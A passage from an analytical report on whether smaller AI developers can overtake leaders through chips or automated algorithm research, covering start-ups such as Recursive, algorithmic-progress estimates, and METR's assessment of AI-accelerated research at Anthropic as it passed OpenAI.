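The second model has a deeper problem because Whitfill and Wu always set research compute at a third of training compute. This in effect assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the model's two main inputs. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 suggest that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs, not a third as much. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because OpenAI's training budget includes runs that never led to a release. The rest matters only if the ratio changed over the years.

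Newer evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This favours the second model, because some improvements apparently help only large models, and small tests could easily miss them.

On the other side, OpenAI's recent use of compute is weak evidence for the first model. OpenAI has been moving research compute to AI agents that write code. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If extra research labour were worthless without more experiments, OpenAI would have little reason to divert chips from experiments. The evidence is weak because the agents started from a very small share of research compute and may mostly save the time of highly paid engineers.

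Cunningham and colleagues consider the question open. They would like a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The answer makes a large difference for a smaller developer. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort and assumes that compute and researchers have equal weight at the leader's present level. In the last row, compute means the number of experiments near full scale.

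| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the researchers and the same compute | Researchers needed to match the leader with half its research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.89 | 7 times | 2.1 times as many |
| 0 | No change | No number is enough |

In the first two rows, a company with half the research compute can keep up by hiring more or better researchers. This works only while people do the research, because AI systems doing the research would need chips too.

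In the last row, where only more experiments help, xAI's strategy of buying chips first looks sensible. A developer that can't afford the chips can get more experiments only by training smaller models. If it has half the leader's research compute and its training runs are half the size, it can run as many near-full-scale experiments as the leader. But its models would then start about 4.5 points behind on Epoch's index, and it might miss improvements that appear only at larger scale.

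## Start-ups betting on better algorithms

xAI tried to reach the front by buying chips. Several younger companies have far less money and hope to get there by automating the search for better algorithms. One of the best funded is Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce. It came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Investors valued it at $4.65 billion.

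Recursive is betting that better algorithms can replace chips. If it had a tenth of the leader's training compute, it would need algorithms ten times as efficient to match it. According to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startup Recursive Superintelligence Secures $650M*, the company wants systems that improve how they learn, instead of relying only on larger models and more compute. Socher also expects early success to build on itself. "As our research loops run autonomously, that advantage will compound," he said when Amazon (2026) announced a cloud contract with the company in July.

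### How much compute Recursive has to make up for

That contract is the best public evidence of how much compute Recursive has. It is worth $410 million over several years, but the announcement doesn't give the number of chips or the contract's exact length. If it lasts three years and all the money goes on chips, it would pay for about 10,000 H100-equivalents at the $1.50 an hour that Meta may have paid, or about 3,500 at Google's $4.50.

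Recursive would therefore have between 0.4% and 1.2% of the research compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. With a λ of 0.6, it would need 14 to 27 times OpenAI's research productivity to progress as fast. Even if it spent all $650 million on chips in one year at the lower price, it would need more than five times OpenAI's productivity.

### How fast algorithms improve

Whether better algorithms can make up for the start-ups' shortage of chips depends partly on how quickly algorithms improve. Estimates of that rate vary widely because they measure different things.

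In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, so algorithmic efficiency grew almost threefold a year. Parker Whitfill and others (2025) estimated 3.5-fold a year for the whole training stack, rather than pretraining alone. In 2026 Ho estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about tenfold a year.

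Researchers can also measure progress by retraining an old model with new methods. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, but it includes gains from software that lets the same chips do more arithmetic per second. According to METR (2026), two separate analyses found that the number of arithmetic operations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

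The last column below shows how many years of progress at each rate would make up for having a tenth of the leader's training compute.

| Measure | Growth in efficiency per year | Years of progress worth ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3 | 2.1 |
| Whole training stack (Whitfill and others) | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Ho's estimate of 2026 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Matching GPT-2, in training time | 2.5 | 2.5 |
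| Matching GPT-2, in arithmetic operations | 1.65 | 4.6 |

The leader's algorithms improve too, so a start-up with a tenth of the compute has to be one to five years *ahead* of the leader in algorithms.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how good their algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies among the biggest unknowns. Anthropic showed investors a chart in which its pretraining efficiency curved upward, but the axis had no numbers, as Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) points out.

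Magic, a small company that wants to automate AI research, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its methods are over ten times as efficient as those of the best open models. Comparisons with published models give little evidence about whether a company could overtake the leader, because the leader may have made some of the same improvements in secret. Magic also prioritizes coding and AI research over subjects such as local news, so its advantage may not extend to every subject.

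### Improvements that are worth more at large scale

All these estimates are based on the assumption that an improvement is equally valuable to small and large developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify its sources.

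First they trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Together these innovations raised training efficiency by a factor of less than ten. They estimated from other published work that the untested innovations added less than another factor of ten. So at small scale they could explain at most a 100-fold gain, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

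Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older network design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The Transformers improved faster as training compute grew, so their advantage was greater in larger models. The benefit of many other innovations changed little with scale. When they extended the trend to the scale of frontier models and added estimates from the literature, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers. METR's summary of the study also mentions Chinchilla, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, as an improvement that helps more at large scale.

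A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. A 6,930-fold gain over the same period is about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite from this work for frontier scale. The frontier figure is less certain because it depends on the trend continuing far beyond the models in the experiments.

Suppose a start-up trains its model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and the leader uses 10²⁶. A new method gives no advantage at 10²⁰ operations, but its advantage grows 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The method would multiply the start-up's effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the leader's by 1.5⁶, or about 11. The table compares this method with other improvements that would also multiply the start-up's effective compute by 5. The last column assumes that each doubling of effective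 compute adds 4.5 points on Epoch's index.

| Improvement | Worth to start-up | Worth to leader | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100 times | 30 points |
| Equally good at every scale | 5 | 5 | 100 times | 30 points |
| Better at large scale | 5 | 11 | 220 times | 35 points |
| Better at small scale | 5 | 2 | 40 times | 24 points |
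| Known only to the start-up | 5 | 1 | 20 times | 19 points |

If the start-up publishes a method that works better at large scale than at small scale, it falls five points further behind. A method that works better at small scale would narrow the gap even if everyone used it. But if future improvements resemble the largest gains of the past decade, the important ones will favour the developer with more compute.

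Such improvements are also harder for a small laboratory to find. In this example, if the start-up tested the method at 10²⁰ operations, it would see no benefit and might drop it. At 10²¹ it would see a 1.5-fold gain, but each test would take ten times as much compute.

### From AutoResearch to the NanoGPT record

Most public evidence on automated algorithm research comes from small models, because experiments on them take minutes. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a program in which an AI agent improves the training code of a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and compares the result with the best so far. It keeps the change if the new version is better, then tries another. Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026) describes how this loop can produce dozens or hundreds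 of improvements without human help.

Karpathy let an agent work on a 12-layer model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He reported that all of them also helped a 24-layer model, and that together they cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Even the 24-layer model was tiny by the standards of 2026.

Recursive tested its own system on the same task. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the system's result with the best from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked together. Recursive's system reduced bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 0.9372 to 0.9109. It also reached the quality of Karpathy's first overnight run in about 1.3 times less training time than the public project's solution. If algorithms normally become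 three times as efficient each year, a 1.3-fold gain is worth almost three months of progress.

That would be a useful lead if it carried over to frontier models, but Recursive did not test this. It found the solution on one type of Nvidia chip and confirmed it on a newer type, still within the five-minute limit. One of the biggest gains came from tables that give the model information about pairs and triplets of neighbouring tokens with little computation. A much larger model with a long training run might learn most of this information without the tables.

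The company's other two results were in older or more technical contests. On SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 small programs that chips run during AI work, its system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754. Faster programs may help at any scale, but there is limited room for further gains because a score of 1 represents the estimated hardware limit. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants train a small model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s, the system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. If efficiency triples each year, that 2.8% gain equals about nine days of progress.

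The speedrun is more informative because it has a long public history. METR's analysis covers 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, a further 3-fold speedup to ideas they adapted, and only a further 1.6-fold speedup to ideas they invented.

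This suggests that a follower may be able to catch up with the leader but would find it hard to overtake. Most of the speed-up came from applying what others already knew, which a leader presumably knows too. The inventions contributed a speed-up of about 1.3-fold a year.

One of the inventions, a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers during training called Muon, became important at the frontier. It first appeared in the speedrun's third record. Z.ai later used it for GLM-4.5, and Moonshot used it for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Moonshot had to modify Muon first because the original version made training unstable at that scale. So a discovery made on eight chips can matter for the largest models, but somebody with many more chips has to make it work there. Muon was also public, so no company gained a lasting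 lead from its invention.

People invented Muon, and by April 2026 the official history listed only four records by AI agents, each working with a human partner. METR's researcher thought none of the four was a deep idea, though they looked much like recent human contributions. One system did find that one of the program's settings had no effect, an error people had missed for months. Nobody published how many attempts the agents had needed or how closely people had guided them.

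Agents are improving quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found in 2025 that models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements, even with detailed hints. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system that tested its own ideas on real chips found a method for training a model after pretraining that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard method. The AI company Prime Intellect later ran 153 experiments in which 18 models, without internet access, tried to improve the speedrun program's optimizer, the type of component that Muon is. None invented a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect was unsure whether the methods they found would work at larger scale.

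Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models at choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results. Both models belong to Anthropic. If automated research depends on having the best model, a start-up has to either rent it from a company it hopes to overtake or do worse research with a weaker model.

Socher does not regard the benchmark results as full recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 talk, also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, he distinguished the kind of system Recursive had shown, which improves a separate small model, from one that can find its own weaknesses and update its own training, tools and code.

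### A complete model from Recursive

Recursive released its first complete model, Flint, in October 2026. In *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, Constantin (2026) describes how the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, worked on the model's data, training methods, network design and the code that runs it. A small team of people and agents built Flint in under four months. Flint has 40 billion parameters, uses 2.5 billion of them for each token, and is fast enough to run on a laptop.

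Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that Flint leads other models of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters on several coding tests. This is stronger evidence than a faster five-minute training run, because many improvements had to work together in a useful product. But a shortage of chips matters least for small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 75 times as many parameters as Flint, was itself behind the leader.

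Some of the system's best results are also in running models more efficiently rather than making them more capable. Nvidia reported that the Eureka Machine's code made Flint 55% faster on one of its desktop machines. An equal gain in a data centre would let Recursive run 55% more AI researchers on the same chips. That would help, but it is a small gain compared with the advantage of a leader that has about a hundred times the compute.

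### A similar bet on chip design

Ricursive Intelligence, a different company with a similar name, wants AI to design better chips, which would train better AI. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, created AlphaChip at Google. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Google used AlphaChip for four generations of its AI chips, and the tool cut the time for deciding where to place a chip's parts from months to hours.

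The company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to a January announcement by Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it. This brought its total funding to $335 million, and it had fewer than ten employees, Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. The founders hope to cut the time it takes to design a chip from years to weeks. AlphaChip has shown that AI can speed up one step of that work, but critics Peddie mentions point out that self-improving AI has so far worked only on narrow tasks.

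Better chip designs would not necessarily help a smaller developer, because a design is valuable mainly to someone who can pay to make the chips in large numbers. Ricursive Intelligence planned to offer its platform first to businesses and the largest cloud companies. The cloud companies supply the leading AI developers, so the leaders might get the better chips first.

### Why better algorithms also help the leader

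Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, but they may not shrink the advantage of having many chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why. Better efficiency has an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get more capability from the compute it already has.

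Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and only the leader can afford it. After algorithms become ten times as efficient, a start-up can train an equally capable model for $100 million. But the leader can still spend $1 billion, which now buys ten times as much effective compute as before and puts it about 15 points ahead of the start-up on Epoch's index. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in compute may keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

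A good public algorithm therefore helps a start-up reach any given level of capability sooner. But the start-up gains on the leader only if the algorithm helps more at small scale, if the leader is slow to adopt it, or if AI approaches a ceiling where more compute adds little.

Recursive has given rivals some chance to benefit from its work by publishing material from its benchmark runs and letting anyone use and change Flint. A young company needs to attract customers, staff and investors, and publishing is a cheap way to do it. The Eureka Machine may be harder to copy than the improvements it finds.

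### When a secret discovery would be enough

A start-up that keeps a discovery secret can overtake the leader if the discovery's benefit at the scale the start-up can afford exceeds the leader's combined advantage in training compute and existing algorithms.

This would be very hard for Recursive. OpenAI's largest training run of 2024 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. If Recursive has 3,500 to 10,000 and its algorithms are otherwise as good, a discovery worth ten times the compute would let it match that run's effective compute in the same number of months. But if OpenAI's largest runs grow in proportion to its total compute, Recursive will need a discovery worth 140 to 180 times the compute to match them by the end of 2026. The largest discoveries Amodei gives as examples are worth about ten times the compute, and companies find those only occasionally.

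A more realistic route is to use a secret discovery to raise money. A start-up with a tenth of OpenAI's compute and otherwise equal algorithms would need a discovery that made its compute a little more than ten times as effective. Owning that many chips at the end of 2026 would cost about $17 billion to $22 billion, based on the cost of Colossus 2. Investors sometimes provide such sums before a company has many customers, as they did for xAI. The start-up would have to convince investors without revealing its method, then get the chips and spend months training before the leader found something equivalent.

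Even then, the lead might not last. Suppose the discovery raises the start-up's efficiency twentyfold, giving it twice the leader's effective compute. If the start-up uses all its chips for research and the leader uses half, the start-up has 20% of the leader's research compute and, with a λ of 0.6, 38% of the leader's k. If p is about 1 and the leader's efficiency triples each year, the leader regains first place after about a year, even if it never learns the secret.

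In this example, the start-up can stay ahead for longer only if its research is at least 2.6 times as productive as the leader's. The Eureka Machine is an attempt to gain such an advantage, but the leaders are automating their research too. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the first released model to receive that rating, according to Way Into AI.

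A start-up's approach might also have room to improve further than the leader's. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes the investment partly this way, as a search for new paths of improvement alongside pretraining. But the start-up would have to get well ahead before the leader adopted the same approach, because the leader could then use far more chips on it.

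## Anthropic passing OpenAI

Anthropic has passed a leader, which no start-up betting on better algorithms has yet done. OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had led research there, left to found Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released its first public Claude model in March 2023. By November 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI and the highest-ranked public model, probably with fewer chips.

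Outsiders have also examined Anthropic's use of AI in research unusually closely, so its case is the best available test of whether self-improvement helped a smaller developer overtake the leader.

### When Anthropic passed on each measure

| Date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Chatbot Arena rank | First, for a few weeks | Second |
| Mid-2025 | Share of business use | 32% | 25% |
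| Third quarter of 2025 | Revenue | $1.4 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 1.19 million | 1.74 million |
| February 2026 | METR's time horizon | 12 hours | 6.5 hours |
| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue | $4.7 billion | About $5.9 billion (interpolated) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue | $11.6 billion | About $7.7 billion (interpolated) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
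| September 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 164 | 166 |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 58 | 53 |
| November 2026 | Rank on the same index | First | Second |

Anthropic first took a lasting lead among business customers. In a Menlo Ventures survey, it had 32% of that market in mid-2025, against 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think*. Dataconomy's *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* (2025) reports that Claude's share among developers was 42% in the same survey. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so the survey may slightly overstate Anthropic's share.

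Anthropic took most of another year to pass OpenAI in total revenue. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the S-1, the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). If OpenAI grew steadily over the year, Anthropic passed it between the first and second quarters of 2026. That was about three years after the first Claude was released, and nine months after Anthropic's revenue was less than half of OpenAI's.

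The two companies count sales through partners differently, though. When a customer buys Claude from a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. Axios (October 2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that a widely reported figure of $70 billion included partner sales in full, and that OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion. If counting partner sales in full also raises OpenAI's quarterly figures by 40%, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's. Its second-quarter revenue would have been $10.8 billion, against Anthropic's $11.6 billion. The second-quarter gap is small enough that Anthropic may not have passed OpenAI until the summer.

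Anthropic probably still had less compute than OpenAI. It had about 68% as much at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute was on course to grow three- to fourfold in 2026. To catch up by the middle of the year, Anthropic would have had to grow its compute about 2.7-fold in six months. Its spending was also about a year behind. Huxiu's percentages imply that Anthropic spent roughly $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, while OpenAI had already spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024.

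Staff numbers are less certain. Huxiu gives Anthropic's revenue per employee as $1.4 million in September 2025 and more than $6.6 million a year later. If these figures annualize the latest quarter's revenue, Anthropic's staff grew from about 4,000 to 10,000. If they use the previous twelve months' revenue, it grew from about 2,000 to 5,000. Anthropic may therefore no longer have been the smaller company by headcount when it overtook OpenAI.

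The top-ranked model has changed several times. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena in March 2024, but a new version of GPT-4 regained first place within weeks. In early 2026 Anthropic led on METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured six and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the two models may have been equally good.

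OpenAI led Epoch's index by two points in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew level in October. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and the new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Fable 5.2 also set the record on Epoch's index that month.

These leads are short. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's own version of Epoch's index, so a two-point lead is about 25 days of progress. The rankings also leave out unreleased models, so although Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in public models, it is uncertain which company has the better AI in private.

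### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. The company meant that Claude can complete most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with people still supervising, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). So people still choose the tasks and check the work. The tasks Claude leads may also matter more or less than the others, so the figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's progress Claude causes.

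Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. More code does not always mean more progress. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time coding, and that their total output follows the simplest standard formula, in which coding and everything else have equal weight. Eight times the code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

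Staff have given higher estimates. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions the claimed fourfold productivity gain from April 2026. It interprets the claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. By November, staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

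### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR instead tried to measure the result by asking whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR's only payment was free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

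METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

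METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

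Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Estimates of algorithmic progress are the most important input to the growth law, so the published assessment cannot settle whether Anthropic's feedback exponent is above 1.

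The redactions are also a small example of a leader limiting diffusion. If the evidence would help rivals, Anthropic had a good commercial reason to remove it, but removing it makes it harder for anyone else to judge how large Anthropic's advantage is.

METR disclosed two further weaknesses. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the size of the effect surprised METR's own team, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

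### A faster trend or one large jump

The estimated size of the acceleration depends on where the faster trend starts and which models are included. In *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the scores up to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the faster trend's slope is 1.86 times the old one if it starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second figure is higher because the trend line is then very short and Mythos Preview largely determines its slope.

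Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above the old trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only one point above the trend. One explanation is that Mythos belonged to a new, larger class of model. A larger model can raise scores once without speeding up later research.

METR's newer data make a single jump less likely, because they include more models, several of them unreleased. dprkay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope, and found that this also fitted well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

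| Method | Recent pace, compared with the old pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| METR's range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos followed by a new slope | 1.63 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

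The shift to reasoning models is a rival explanation that applies to the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline began in March 2024, before Anthropic had any reasoning models, and ended after Anthropic had released several. Some of the later speed-up could therefore come from the shift to reasoning models. METR may have ruled this out with the redacted evidence, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

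### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that AI has mainly sped up work on algorithms. If algorithms and training compute each used to provide half of all progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double while compute grows as before. If algorithms used to provide two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

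Cotra also assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor requires multiplying labour productivity by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes the algorithmic speed-up to be two to three times, which requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the labour multiplier needed at present at about ten.

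This roughly agrees with the staff's own estimate of 12 times, but the two estimates are not equally strong. Cotra's depends on METR's doubling being right and on AI having caused most of it. If the increase were only 1.4 times instead of a doubling, Cotra's method would give a much smaller gain. Cotra's estimate is still far above the fourfold gain behind the September calibration of 9% per index point, although staff were also using better models by then.

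### The August report and the November threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it plans to take as its models improve, has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. The baseline includes the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had made without significant help from AI, so an unusually slow earlier period doesn't count as the baseline.

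In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but the company said the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

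METR criticised the public report for understating this, and said Anthropic would have told readers more by describing the acceleration as roughly twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking it had not.

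On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. This does not contradict the announcement, which was about where Anthropic expects its research to go rather than any single model. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

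Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. A rival that sees only released models would presumably notice even later and have less time to respond.

### AI-assisted research at OpenAI and Google

Whether AI help gave Anthropic an advantage depends on how much help its rivals were getting. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated "researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's rapid shift of research compute to coding agents and its "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest it was not far behind Anthropic in using AI for research.

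Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 on AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve made one important computation in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The model did help to train its successors, but a 1% saving is tiny compared with a doubling of the overall pace. Google's agents have improved a great deal since then.

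Musk of xAI said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop," according to ABC News. These disclosures can't be used to rank the companies because they report different things. Anthropic gave the share of work that Claude leads, OpenAI described what a system can do, and Google measured the gain from one improvement. Anthropic encouraged its competitors to publish figures like its own, which would make a comparison possible.

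### Whether the speed-up came in time

A speed-up that began in October 2025 can't explain why businesses already preferred Claude in mid-2025, and it isn't needed to explain most of Anthropic's revenue growth. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic had 40% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so at those rates it would have caught up after about ten months, around the middle of 2026. According to the reported figures, it caught up a few months earlier than that, and better models may be part of the reason.

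The timing fits the model rankings better, but only in the second half of 2026. A model can only speed up research on its successors, which take months to train and test. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so Anthropic must have done much of the work on it in 2025, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part that year. By the time of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, AI had been helping substantially for longer.

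Even then, self-improvement explains the overtaking only if it helped Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic's old pace was about 15.5 points a year on its own version of Epoch's index, so going 1.9 times as fast added about 14 points over a year. If OpenAI had continued at Anthropic's old pace, it would have needed a 14-point lead in October 2025 for the two to be level in October 2026, as they were on Epoch's own index. That is almost the whole difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and much more than any lead OpenAI is likely to have had at the time. The two indexes aren't identical, but the discrepancy is too large for that to matter much, so OpenAI must have sped up as well.

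Anthropic may still have needed AI help to keep up with its rivals, even if that help was not what let it overtake OpenAI. If METR's 80% figure is right, AI now adds about 12 points a year at the doubled pace, so a developer that gave it up while its rivals kept it would soon be far behind. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company itself holds this view. Its core plan is to "close the loop" of self-improvement, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

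### Coding, chips, staff and consumers

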